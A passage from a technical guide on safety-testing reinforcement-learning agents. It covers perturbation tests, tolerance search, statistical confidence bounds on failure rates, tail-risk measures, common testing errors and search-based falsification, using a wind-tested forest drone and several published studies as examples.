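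IGCARL's success rose from 74.5% to 87.2% when the error limit increased from 0.03 to 0.05, which is suspicious. Every error within 0.03 is also within 0.05, so a larger limit cannot improve the true worst case for one frozen agent. Either the team trained a separate agent for each limit, or the adversary missed some harmful errors at 0.05. Because a search can miss such errors, the true worst case may be worse than the one a test finds.

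Such tests are most relevant where someone might tamper with the sensors. They are too pessimistic for ordinary wear and weather, and testers cannot turn the results into a failure rate without knowing how often the tested errors occur.

### Choosing the conditions

The hazard analysis is the best guide to which kinds of perturbation to include. If one of the drone's unsafe control actions is avoiding the tree too late, testers should delay the sensors or hide the tree until the last moment. If another is avoiding it too weakly, they should reduce motor power and add wind. They should include these perturbations even if the developers trained the agent to handle them. In the *RobustRLlib* experiments, agents did not reliably do best under the type of disturbance their training method was meant to address.

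Perturbation sizes should come from measurements. For one task, in which a two-armed robot inserts a battery into a computer mouse, the library's developers used logs from the real robot, which showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians, or about one degree. They made these values the second of four levels, so that the tests covered conditions both milder and more severe than those measured on the robot. For the drone, similar data could come from flight logs, sensor calibrations and wind measurements at the height of the route. The levels should increase until the agent fails, because otherwise the tests show only that its limit lies beyond the highest level tested.

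How much a perturbation changes the input is a poor guide to how much it harms performance. In the same battery task, the strongest blur altered the camera images by only 13% but cut performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much and had almost no effect.

Testers then have to choose between fixed levels and random draws. Fixed levels show where performance drops and let a team compare agents under identical conditions. Random draws from the conditions expected in use give an overall failure rate and also test values between the fixed levels. Suppose 60% of a drone's flights take place in still air, 30% at 2.25 m/s, 9% at 4.5 m/s and 1% at 9 m/s. At the forest drone's success rates, 0.9% of all flights would fail, and half of those failures would come from the windiest 1% of flights. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the strongest winds,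 for which the wind record may contain few measurements.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests industrial controllers under two separate sets of conditions. The first set is concentrated near the point where a controller begins to fail, so reusing it to estimate how often the controller fails would exaggerate the rate. The method instead estimates the failure rate using fresh conditions drawn from a written specification of expected use, 70% of them ordinary and 30% stressful. The specification has to be accurate. When conditions departed from it by 30%, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 19.4%.

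Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. RL-STPA lists eight kinds of disturbance. With an undisturbed level and four others for each, and 20 flights per condition, the number of flights would be:

| Design | Conditions | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| One disturbance at a time | 33 | 660 |
| Every pair of disturbances | 448 | 8,960 |
| Every combination of all eight | 390,625 | about 7.8 million |

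Testing one disturbance at a time keeps the number of tests manageable and shows which disturbance caused a failure, but it misses interactions. *RobustRLlib* combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noise and delay on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using ranges from a real humanoid robot project. The combination reduced performance more than any of its parts did alone, and both tested agents fell below half their undisturbed score. A reasonable compromise is to test every disturbance alone, then the pairs that tend to occur together, such as wind and a heavy parcel, and then random combinations of all of them.

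The final choice is how long each disturbance lasts. *Beyond Conservatism* uses a jolt of a single time step to test recovery, and changes in mass or friction to test whether a controller copes with a persistent difference. The hopping-robot tests include motors whose strength stays at 80%, declines to 80% over 1,000 steps, or rises and falls. They also include a push of a tenth of a second every two seconds. The timing of a short disturbance needs to vary as well, because a gust is much less dangerous in open air than beside a tree trunk.

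### The drone in wind and among trees

Senczyszyn and colleagues used an automatic search over 50 trials to choose the settings for the drone's 20 million training steps, including a learning rate of 0.0003. In each test flight, the agent had to reach a point as far beyond the obstacle as its starting point was in front of it.

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate | Successes in 20 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
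| One tree | None | 100% | 20 |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% | 20 |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% | 19 |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% | 11 |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% | 8 |
| Three-tree cluster | None | 90% | 18 |

The team reports 20 flights in each of the three conditions whose flight paths it plotted (one tree in still air, the cluster, and one tree at 9 m/s). The percentages for the other conditions are all multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 flights each. With so few flights, the percentages are very uncertain, and even 20 successes out of 20 do not show that the failure rate is low.

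The team attributed the failures mainly to one unsafe control action, avoiding the obstacle too weakly. Near the cluster, the drone turned but not far enough. At 9 m/s it turned too little in some flights and too much in others. The definition in the team's table covers only turning too little, so excessive turns need a separate entry. They may also need a different remedy, because rewarding harder turns would make them worse.

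Success fell from 95% to 55% between 4.5 and 9 m/s, and the team tested nothing in between. Success might hold up to 8 m/s or start falling at 5 m/s. The team's limit of 4.5 m/s is the cautious response to this gap, although one flight in 20 failed at that speed. Flights at 5, 6, 7 and 8 m/s would have been more informative than those at 18 m/s.

All the windy flights involved a single tree, and the cluster flights took place in still air. If wind of 4.5 m/s and the cluster caused failures independently, about 86% of flights with both would succeed. The true figure could be much lower, because a cluster leaves less room for a drone that the wind is pushing sideways. A forest contains both, so the tests should have covered this combination before the stronger winds.

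The published tests also cover only a small part of the method. The paper proposes a grid search with importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects the failure estimate for the oversampling. It reports results for only five wind levels and one alternative obstacle. The 2025 slides list sensor and action noise, input delay and partly hidden surroundings as perturbations but give no results for them. The evidence therefore supports a wind limit for one kind of obstacle, but it does not show how the agent performs with a dirty range-finder or a slow motor.

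### Robustness and recovery on a power grid

A success rate does not show whether an agent resisted a disturbance or was disrupted and then recovered. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) measure resistance and recovery separately for an agent that reroutes electricity to prevent overloaded lines. They tested it on a small simulated grid over 35 episodes, each lasting up to four simulated weeks (8,064 five-minute steps). The perturbations changed only the agent's input, not the grid itself.

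Their basic measure of robustness is the reward lost to the disturbance. They also count the steps before a blackout and the decisions that change. For recovery, they time the fall to the lowest reward and the climb back:

$$L = \sum_{k} R^{u}_k - \sum_{k} R^{p}_k, \qquad T_{\text{fall}} = h_{\min} - h_p, \qquad T_{\text{rise}} = h_{\max} - h_{\min}$$

*R*ᵘ and *R*ᵖ are the undisturbed and disturbed rewards at step *k*. The disturbance starts at *h*ₚ, the reward is lowest at *h*ₘᵢₙ, and the highest reward after that is at *h*ₘₐₓ.

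The team compared three sources of disturbance. The first imitated faulty meters by setting a random measurement to zero or multiplying it by a random factor. Each fault lasted 30 minutes on average. The second calculated errors of up to 10% that made the agent's best action look less attractive. The third was an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to decide when and how to interfere.

| Disturbance | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | Average climb back, in steps |
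|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.64 | 527 |
| Random fault at every step | 33.7 | 0.84 | 405 |
| Calculated errors | 1.7 | 0.62 | 467 |
| Trained adversary | 53.4 | 0.38 | 518 |

The agent usually kept more than 90% of its total reward and survival time against random faults and calculated errors, but it kept less than 30% of both against the trained adversary. Yet the adversary caused the fewest separate drops in reward, and the agent's recovery figures against it look unremarkable. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the worst failures never appear as slow recoveries.

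The definition of recovery also gives a climbing time for an agent that never regains its former level, because some later reward is always the highest. Tjhay and colleagues partly address this by reporting the lowest and highest rewards too. A qualification test should set a target, such as 95% of undisturbed performance within a fixed time, and count every episode that ends before reaching it as a failure to recover. For the drone, the target could be level flight at normal speed within two seconds of a gust. This would also test whether the drone recovers from an excessive manoeuvre.

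Wibowo and colleagues also measure recovery time and the performance regained, but they do so to assess how agents adapt after a change. A frozen agent cannot learn, so it can recover only with behaviour it already has.

### How large a deviation a controller tolerates

Testers can also turn the procedure round and look for the smallest disturbance that causes a failure. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, say that a controller tolerates a deviation δ if the system meets its requirement in every possible run with that deviation. They then look for the nearest deviation that it does not tolerate:

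$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta - \delta_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\tau}\, \rho(\tau, \delta) < 0$$

δ₀ denotes the normal conditions, and ρ is the margin by which run τ meets the requirement. For the forest drone, ρ could be its smallest distance from a tree minus 0.25 m, which is negative when the drone comes within 0.25 m of a tree.

Zhang and colleagues ran an automated search on six simulated systems, scaling distances so that different parameters were comparable. The smallest deviation that caused a violation was 0.020 for a lunar lander and 0.256 for a cart balancing a pole, although the two controllers may look equally good under normal conditions.

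These values are upper limits on what a controller tolerates, because a better search might find a failure closer to normal conditions. For a cruise control system, one version of the search found a violation at 0.110 and another only at 0.138. Testers should also scale each parameter by how much it varies in service, because changes of the same size can differ in likelihood. A 10% change in friction can happen whenever it rains, but a 10% change in gravity does not happen on Earth.

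More recent work maps a larger part of the boundary between success and failure. The search by Jang and colleagues needed an average of 152 simulation runs across a simulated paper mill and a simulated chemical plant, compared with 185 for the closest competitor and 280 to 320 for two of the other alternatives. The disturbances in the paper mill were noise, delay and drift. A search of this kind would place most of the drone's flights between 4.5 and 9 m/s. It would still find the simulator's boundary, which may differ from the real machine's.

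### How perturbation tests mislead

Some conditions are impossible for any controller. The forest drone is limited to 15 m/s. If that is a limit on its speed through the air, it cannot make headway against a wind of 18 m/s. Testers can identify such conditions by calculating the available thrust and by running a reference controller that has access to the simulator's true state. If the reference controller also fails, testers may learn little about the agent from that condition. The operating limits should still exclude the condition, since the drone would crash in it.

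A disturbance may also have too little effect in the simulator, or none. The drone got past the tree in 40% of flights in 18 m/s wind, which is surprising because its top speed is lower than that. The wind may have come from the side or from behind (the paper does not give its direction), or the simulated wind may have pushed too weakly. To check, testers can fly the drone with and without wind, using the same random seed and a fixed sequence of commands in place of the agent. The two paths should differ by about as much as a hand calculation predicts. Logging the disturbed observation and the command that reaches the motors will also show whether clipping has cancelled the noise.

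The agent's reward is not enough for this check. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, exposed 21 frozen agents controlling a simulated running robot to eight disturbances, including 1% and 3% sensor noise, pushes of 5 and 10 newtons, and a 10% increase in gravity. Each disturbance began in the 15th of 50 episodes, so the earlier episodes served as that agent's baseline. The reward moved outside its normal range in only 44% of the 168 trials. Statistics on the observations and actions did so in 89%, although the team did not measure how often these statistics raise false alarms. Many of the disturbances therefore probably reached the agent without much effect on its reward. A tester looking only at the reward could not have distinguished these cases from trials in which the disturbance was never applied.

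Choosing the levels after seeing the results can mislead readers in the same way as adjusting the pass mark. If an agent fails at 6 m/s, the team may be tempted to report 5 m/s as the top of the range and leave out the failed flights. A dated test plan that lists every level in advance makes such omissions visible, as does a rule that the team must publish the results for every level. Even an honest study can have a milder form of this problem. For example, the team chose the drone's limit of 4.5 m/s from the same flights it uses to support that limit, and one more or one fewer lucky flight could have changed it. Before relying on such a limit, the team should fly new episodes at and just below it, with new random seeds.

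## From test counts to a bound on the failure rate

Before a team flies new episodes to confirm a limit such as the drone's 4.5 m/s, it has to work out how many it needs to rule out a given failure rate. Twenty flights without a failure don't rule out a rate of one in 20, because an agent that fails that often on average still has a 36% chance of completing all 20.

### Episodes without a failure

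Suppose the agent fails with the same probability *p* in every episode, and no episode affects another. The chance of *n* clean episodes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers choose a small probability of error δ, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence, and find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

$$(1-p_U)^n = \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-\delta^{1/n}$$

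This value, *p*ᵤ, is the upper confidence bound. If the true failure probability were any higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. Solving for *n* gives the number of clean episodes that support a pass mark *p*\*:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p^*)}$$

At 95% confidence, this is roughly 3 divided by the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
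| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 500,000 | about 1.5 million |

The last two rows are the pass marks from the earlier example of a drone over a quiet forest and over a busy footpath. At six minutes a flight, one real drone would need 17 years of continuous flying to complete 1.5 million flights. A team could instead run the flights in parallel in a simulator, or reduce the number needed with importance sampling.

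The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If many teams test agents this way, at most 5% of them will get a bound below their agent's true failure rate. A particular agent's chance of meeting the pass mark may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such agents usually are.

*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) automates this calculation in a plug-in for a common Python testing tool. The tester enters the highest acceptable failure probability and the probability of error, and the plug-in calculates the number of runs. For a failure probability of 1% at 98% confidence, it gives 390 runs, the same as the formula above. The plug-in stops at the first failure, which the paper treats as proof that the program breaks its requirement. This is too strict, because an agent that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the allowed rate, has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 390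 runs.

### Allowing some failures

A fairer plan tolerates a few failures in exchange for more episodes. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard bound for this case in 1934. If *k* of *n* episodes fail, the upper bound is the failure probability at which *k* or fewer failures would have probability δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

With *k* = 0, only one term remains, and the equation becomes the one for clean episodes. Statistics software computes the bound as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The bound has at least its stated confidence for every number of episodes and every true failure rate. The "plus or minus" interval from the normal distribution can fall short of its stated confidence, especially when failures are rare.

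The table shows how many episodes a team needs for a pass mark of 5%. The figures for 90% confidence come from GS and colleagues.

| Failures | Episodes needed, 90% confidence | Episodes needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |
| 5 | 184 | 208 |
| 10 | 306 | 336 |

An agent that fails in 1% of episodes has only a 55% chance of completing 59 episodes without a failure. If the team instead plans 153 episodes and allows up to three failures, the same agent passes about 93% of the time. An agent that fails in exactly 5% of episodes still passes no more than 5% of the time under either plan.

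The number of episodes needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the pass mark. With 100 failures, the team needs 2,275 episodes in total to pass at 90% confidence, which is an observed rate of 4.4%.

### What the drone's 20 flights can support

The forest drone made 20 flights in each condition. The table gives one-sided bounds, each at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Failures in 20 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
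|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, still air | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| One tree, 2.25 m/s | 0 | 0% | 13.9% |
| One tree, 4.5 m/s | 1 | 0.3% | 21.6% |
| One tree, 9 m/s | 9 | 25.9% | 65.3% |
| One tree, 18 m/s | 12 | 39.4% | 78.3% |
| Three-tree cluster, still air | 2 | 1.8% | 28.3% |

The drop in success from 55% at 9 m/s to 40% at 18 m/s may be chance. If the drone were equally likely to fail at both wind speeds, a gap of three or more failures between the two groups would arise about half the time. The increase in failures between 4.5 and 9 m/s is almost certainly real, since a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

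Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the agent was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s. Their results at that speed are compatible with a failure in more than one flight in five, and even the results in still air, where no flight failed, are compatible with one in seven. Pooling the three calmest conditions gives one failure in 60 flights and an upper bound of 7.7% on the failure rate, but that bound applies only to a service that flies equally often in each of the three conditions.

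Whether the single failure at 4.5 m/s counts against the agent depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is a 10% failure rate, the failure is unremarkable. If it is one in 1,000, an agent that met the requirement would have only a 2% chance of failing at least once in 20 flights, and about a 6% chance over all 60. The flights would then be evidence, though not conclusive, that the agent is not good enough. To support that pass mark, the team would need 2,995 clean flights at 4.5 m/s.

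These bounds also cover only failures to get past the tree. Without a count of separation violations, nobody can calculate a bound for the combined definition of failure. The results show roughly where performance collapses but do not establish a safe limit.

### CORE-RL: 10,000 episodes per condition

CORE-RL, a method by GS and colleagues, is an example of a larger test. They designed it for customers who receive an agent as a sealed program or a remote service, such as a mobile network operator buying software that adjusts antennas. The customer can send observations and receive actions but cannot see the weights, the reward or the training data. The customer can still count failures, because this requires only the outcome of each episode.

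The team trained agents with four algorithms on each of three simulated tasks: making a four-legged robot run, steering a point-like robot to a goal, and steering a car to a goal. The algorithms were proximal policy optimization, trust region policy optimization, and a version of each trained to keep the average safety cost within a budget of 25. The team used the combined definition of failure, with a safety budget of 100 per episode and a pass mark of 5%.

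The team ran each agent for 10,000 episodes in each condition. For sensor and action noise, it combined three levels of each, which made nine conditions. To be 90% confident that all nine bounds were correct at once, it used a Bonferroni correction, dividing the permitted 10% chance of error by nine and calculating each bound at 98.9% confidence.

Only two of the 12 agents passed without any disturbance. The table gives the observed failure rate, with the upper bound in brackets.

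| Training algorithm | Four-legged robot | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization | 99.1% (99.3%) | 19.5% (20.4%) | 10.6% (11.3%) |
| The same, cost-limited | 80.9% (81.8%) | 13.7% (14.5%) | 7.8% (8.4%) |
| Trust region policy optimization | 99.9% (99.9%) | 19.7% (20.6%) | 12.3% (13.1%) |
| The same, cost-limited | 0.8% (1.0%), pass | 4.6% (5.1%) | 2.9% (3.3%), pass |

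The best car agent failed in 4.60% of episodes, below the 5% pass mark, but the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%. It was rejected because the test did not rule out a true failure rate above 5% with the required confidence, though the true rate may be lower. Without the correction for nine conditions, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the agent would have passed. It would also have passed a planned test of about 16,000 episodes with the same observed failure rate.

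This agent's other results show how easily a verdict near the pass mark can change. It passed with Gaussian action noise of 5% and 10% of the permitted range, although it had failed without noise. It also passed in all six conditions with a delay of two or five time steps, although GS and colleagues describe it as unreliable under delay. Its failure rate in three separate sets of undisturbed episodes was 4.60%, 4.59% and 4.81%. Chance alone moves the rate by about 0.2 percentage points in 10,000 episodes, which is enough to change the verdict. Following the verdicts literally would mean allowing the car to operate with noisy steering but not with good steering, so it would be more sensible to conclude that the agent is too close to the pass mark and needs improvement.

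Noise had very different effects on the two agents that had passed.

| Gaussian noise | Four-legged robot | Point robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% (1.0%) | 2.9% (3.3%) |
| Action, 5% of range | 13.1% (13.9%) | 3.1% (3.5%) |
| Action, 10% of range | 36.0% (37.1%) | 3.0% (3.4%) |
| Sensors, 5% of range | 92.0% (92.6%) | 38.9% (40.0%) |
| Sensors, 10% of range | 92.0% (92.6%) | 67.4% (68.5%) |

With 5% sensor noise, the four-legged robot never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 episodes. But it usually ended the episode early, so a customer who counted only safety violations would have recorded no failures.

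GS and colleagues draw the certified region by plotting sensor noise against action noise and marking the area around the conditions whose bounds are at or below 5%. For the point robot, this area covers action noise up to 10% with no sensor noise. For the four-legged robot, it contains only the undisturbed condition. The statistical guarantee applies only to the tested points, not to the space between them. For example, nobody has tested whether the four-legged robot tolerates 1% or 4% action noise.

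The team also reports a region for adversarial noise. The four-legged robot failed in only 3.1% of episodes when adversarial sensor disturbances were limited to 0.06, but in 91.2% under ordinary uniform noise with a setting of 0.05. If the limit and the setting used the same units, an adversary could have copied the uniform noise and caused at least as many failures. Either the units differ or the search for harmful disturbances was very weak, so a customer should not treat this region as evidence of resistance to attack.

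All 12 agents came from a single random seed, so the study cannot show which algorithm is best, even though the two agents that passed used the same one. Using a single seed does not weaken the pass-or-fail result for any individual agent.

### Why the reward bounds were useless

GS and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on each agent's average reward. For one point-robot agent, the average over 10,000 episodes was 26.45 and the lower bound was −273.54. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any result that always lies between two known limits *a* and *b*:

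$$\mu \ge \hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here μ̂ is the average over *N* episodes, and μ is the true average. With 10,000 episodes and an error probability of 0.1/9 per condition, the square-root term is 0.015. The gap between the average and the bound was 300, so the team must have assumed a reward range of about 20,000. With that range, narrowing the gap to 1 would take about 900 million episodes.

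The formula gives such a cautious bound because it uses the range and ignores how much the results varied. Lowering the true average by 300 would require about 1.5% of episodes to lose the full 20,000. Testers would notice that many losses, about 150 in 10,000 episodes.

A realistic range is the best remedy. If the reward rules allowed a range of only 200, the gap would shrink to 3. The team has to derive the range from those rules and the length of an episode, because the highest and lowest rewards in the test do not show what else could happen. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, also use the empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the measured standard deviation *s* into account:

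$$\mu \ge \hat{\mu} - \sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} - \frac{7(b-a)\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}$$

If the point robot's rewards had a standard deviation of 10, this would cut the gap from 300 to about 25, even with the range of 20,000.

GS and colleagues' reward bound is a lower bound on the agent's average reward, although they describe it as the minimum reward the agent would receive. Individual episodes can score far below it.

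*PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a free tool that chooses among these formulas for agents that use Gymnasium, the most common software interface for simulated tasks. The user states whether the result is a yes-or-no outcome, a number with known limits or a number without limits. The user also states whether to run a fixed number of episodes or continue until the interval is narrow enough. For yes-or-no outcomes, the tool can use Clopper–Pearson only if the user asks for "sound" methods, which keep their stated confidence in all cases.

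By default, the tool uses the normal approximation, which fails when the test runs contain no failures. For one of Gros and colleagues' agents, it estimated a collision probability of 0 and reported a 95% interval from 0 to 0. The interval had no width because it depends on the measured variation, and identical results have none. By contrast, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound after 1,000 episodes without a collision is 0.3%. Anyone using the tool for qualification should switch on the sound methods.

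### Averages and tails

Even when the average safety cost is tightly bounded, a minority of episodes can be dangerous. In GS and colleagues' undisturbed tests, the best car had a slightly lower average cost than the best four-legged robot (28.9 against 29.7). But the car exceeded the budget of 100 in 3% of episodes, while the robot never exceeded it in 10,000 episodes.

A failure probability captures this difference but not how bad the failures were. The *conditional value at risk* fills this gap. For α = 0.05, it is the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes:

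$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_v \left\{ v + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-v,\,0)\right] \right\}$$

The minimum occurs when *v* equals the value at risk, the cost at which the worst 5% of episodes begins. The second term adds the average amount by which the costs of those episodes exceed that value. A tester can estimate the measure from 1,000 episodes by averaging the 50 highest costs. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) recommends this measure for reinforcement learning because expected values can fail to reflect rare, severe events.

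The estimate rests on few episodes. A test of 100 episodes has only five in its worst 5%, and one bad crash can dominate their mean. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives confidence bounds for the measure, which require a known maximum cost. One common bound assumes that the test missed some episodes with this maximum cost. At 95% confidence, the assumed share is 3.9% of all episodes after a test of 1,000, and 1.2% after 10,000. After 1,000 episodes, more than three-quarters of the worst 5% is therefore assumed rather than observed.

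For qualification, a stricter limit on dangerous failures is usually easier to support, because Clopper–Pearson also works for the count of dangerous failures. The mean of the worst 5% is more useful for comparing candidate agents and checking whether retraining has made failures milder.

### Errors that void a bound

All these formulas assume independent episodes and a test plan that does not depend on the results. A team can break either assumption without noticing.

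*Episodes that share a cause.* Suppose a drone always fails in 5% of forests and never in the others. The team generates ten forests and flies 100 times in each. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a bad one. The team then has 1,000 flights without a failure and a bound of 0.3%, but the true failure rate is 5%. The bound is too low because the team has tested only ten independent forests. As Schnitzer and colleagues explain, a bound on the next episode in a new environment can use only one run from each environment. The forest drone always started at the same distance from its tree, so its 20 flights in still air may also have been less varied than 20 independent flights would be.

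Schnitzer and colleagues run the agent repeatedly in each environment. They calculate a bound for each environment from its own runs, then count how many environments meet the required performance. From this count they calculate a lower bound on the share of new environments that would meet it, allowing for errors in both steps. In one example they used 250 environments with 1,000 runs each. When they compared such bounds with 10 million further runs per type of task, none of the bounds was too optimistic. Unlike a single failure rate, the final bound describes the share of environments in which the agent performs well enough, so it suits a drone that will fly the same route every day, where the customer wants to know whether that route is one of the bad ones.

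*Stopping when the result looks good* makes an agent more likely to pass. Suppose a team plans 59 flights for a pass mark of 5%. After one failure, it uses the table above to extend the test to 93 flights. It extends the test to 124 flights after a second failure and to 153 after a third. Each row of the table is correct by itself, but the team has given the agent four chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5% now passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

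GS and colleagues recommend adding episodes only while the preliminary results suggest that certification is still feasible. This is harmless if the team fixes the final number in advance and stops early only to reject the agent, but it is an error to keep extending the test until the agent passes. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) warns against this practice in comparisons of two robot controllers. It offers a sequential test as an alternative, which spreads the permitted error over all the planned looks at the data. Such tests are especially valuable on hardware, where each trial is expensive.

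*Testing many conditions.* If an agent is exactly at the pass mark in nine conditions, and the team tests each at 90% confidence, there is a 61% chance that it will pass at least one by luck. Dividing the permitted error by nine keeps this chance below 10% and requires a modest amount of extra testing. For a pass mark of a 5% failure rate, the number of failure-free episodes needed per condition rises from 45 to 88.

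A team needs the correction if it draws a region from whichever conditions passed, as GS and colleagues do. It does not need the correction if it accepts the agent only when every condition on a fixed list passes, because an agent that is unfit in any one condition has at most a 10% chance of passing there. GS and colleagues corrected within each family of disturbances but not across families. They tested the car agents with seven families, each at 90% confidence. If errors in the families were independent, the chance of at least one wrong bound could be about half.

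A bound on the failure rate is unreliable if it uses the same episodes that were used to choose the agent. Suppose a team trains ten agents, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and flies each one 59 times. There is a 39% chance that at least one agent will have no failures. If the team picks that agent and reports a bound from those flights, the agent will look safer than the others when it was only lucky. The team should choose an agent with one set of episodes, then test only that agent on a new set to compute the bound.

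The same problem arises within a single training run. Gros and colleagues measured agents repeatedly during training and found that an agent often did not perform best when its training score was highest. They therefore advise developers to evaluate an agent at intervals and keep the best version. That is good advice for development, but it means choosing among many candidates, so the chosen version still needs a fresh test.

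### A bound covers only the conditions sampled

A team that avoids all these errors can still be wrong about how the agent will perform in service, because the bound applies only to new episodes drawn in the same way as the tested ones. Schnitzer and colleagues state this requirement for their own guarantee and leave the move from simulation to the real world, where conditions may differ, for future work.

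In GS and colleagues' tests with a car, the best agent failed in 4.6% of episodes in the normal layout, with a bound of 5.1%. When the team made what it called a "mild" change to the positions of objects, the failure rate rose to 18.9%. Under the "hard" change it was 15.8%. Another 10,000 episodes in the normal layout would have made the first bound more precise but provided no information about the failure rates under the two changes.

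A simple calculation shows the effect on a pass mark. Let *q* be the share of episodes in service that fall outside the tested conditions. If the team knows nothing about how the agent behaves there, it has to assume that every such episode could fail:

$$p_{\text{service}} \le (1-q)\,p_U + q$$

If 1% of a drone's deliveries are among kinds of trees that the test did not include, the overall bound on its failure rate cannot fall below 1%, even after a million test flights without a failure. That is ten times a pass mark of one in 1,000. To lower the bound, the team has to test those conditions as well or keep the drone out of them.

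## Searching for rare failures and estimating their frequency

To show that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 flights, a team needs almost 30,000 flights without a failure. If it draws the flights at random, most will take place in easy conditions, and the team will learn little from them. Search methods use earlier results to choose conditions in which the agent is more likely to fail, so they usually find failures sooner. The team still has to estimate separately how often those failures will happen in service.

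### Whether a failure exists and how often it occurs

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any single case in which the system breaks a requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability. Failure probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all failures. If *F* is the set of test cases that end in failure and *P*(*x*) is the probability of meeting case *x* in service, the three tasks are:

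$$\text{find any } x \in F, \qquad \max_{x \in F} P(x), \qquad \sum_{x \in F} P(x)$$

A single failure proves that the agent can fail and gives the developers something to fix, but the pass mark applies to the total probability of failure. If a search finds 500 ways for the forest drone to hit a tree, all 500 might need a gust that blows once in a century, or a few might need only a light breeze. The count is 500 either way, and it would grow if the team searched for another day.

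Dividing the number of failures by the number of tests does not estimate how often an agent will fail in use, because the search decides which tests to run. In *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a simulated robot arm with a scripted controller succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 cases spread evenly over the test range, and in 63.9% of another 10,000 concentrated near the boundary between success and failure. The second rate was higher because most of the full range was too hard for the arm. Pooling the two sets gives 48.6%. None of these figures predicts the success rate in a factory, which has its own mix of objects and surfaces.

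### Falsification by optimisation

The simplest search treats failure as an optimisation problem. For the forest drone, it would work like this:

1. The testers choose what can vary, such as the wind and the position of the tree, and set limits on each.
2. They run the agent and calculate its margin, here its smallest distance from the tree minus 0.25 m.
3. An optimiser proposes new conditions, usually close to those that gave the smallest margins.
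4. The search stops when the margin becomes negative or the budget runs out.

The optimiser can use the margin to distinguish a near miss from a flight that was never close to crashing. If each test returned only "crash" or "no crash", the results would not guide the search until the first crash. A search that finds no failure is weak evidence that none exists, because the optimiser may have converged on a moderately difficult case and missed a worse one elsewhere.

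### Searching where recovery is hard

Another approach is to start the agent close to the point of no return. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, did this with agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. They first ran a simple search program that tried to finish the level, going back to try another action whenever it reached an unsafe state. This search identified *boundary states*, from which one action leads to certain failure and another still leads to safety. They then placed the agent at or just before these states and counted how often it avoided failure.

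Because the game can respond to the same action in different ways, the search has to repeat each action. If the rarest response has a probability of 10%, the search needs 22 repetitions for a 90% chance of seeing it. This is the same calculation as for test flights without a failure.

A drone flying at 15 m/s towards a wall too wide to fly around needs 11.25 m to stop if it can brake at 10 m/s². A test that starts 12 m from the wall shows whether the agent brakes in time, but from 11 m the drone will crash whatever the agent does. A failure from 12 m is evidence about the agent's ability to recover, but neither test gives its failure rate, because neither measures how often the agent would get that close to a wall at that speed on a normal flight.

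*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) presents STARLA, which searches for whole episodes that end in failure. A machine-learning model uses recorded episodes to estimate how likely an episode is to fail. A genetic algorithm repeatedly selects the most promising episodes, recombines them and alters them. To reduce the number of states, STARLA treats two states as the same if the agent gives every available action a similar value in both. On two simple control tasks, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes.

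### Mutation fuzzing

*Fuzzing* comes from software testing. A fuzzer generates large numbers of test cases automatically in order to provoke failures. Most fuzzers for reinforcement-learning agents work by mutation:

1. Start with a pool of ordinary test cases, called seeds.
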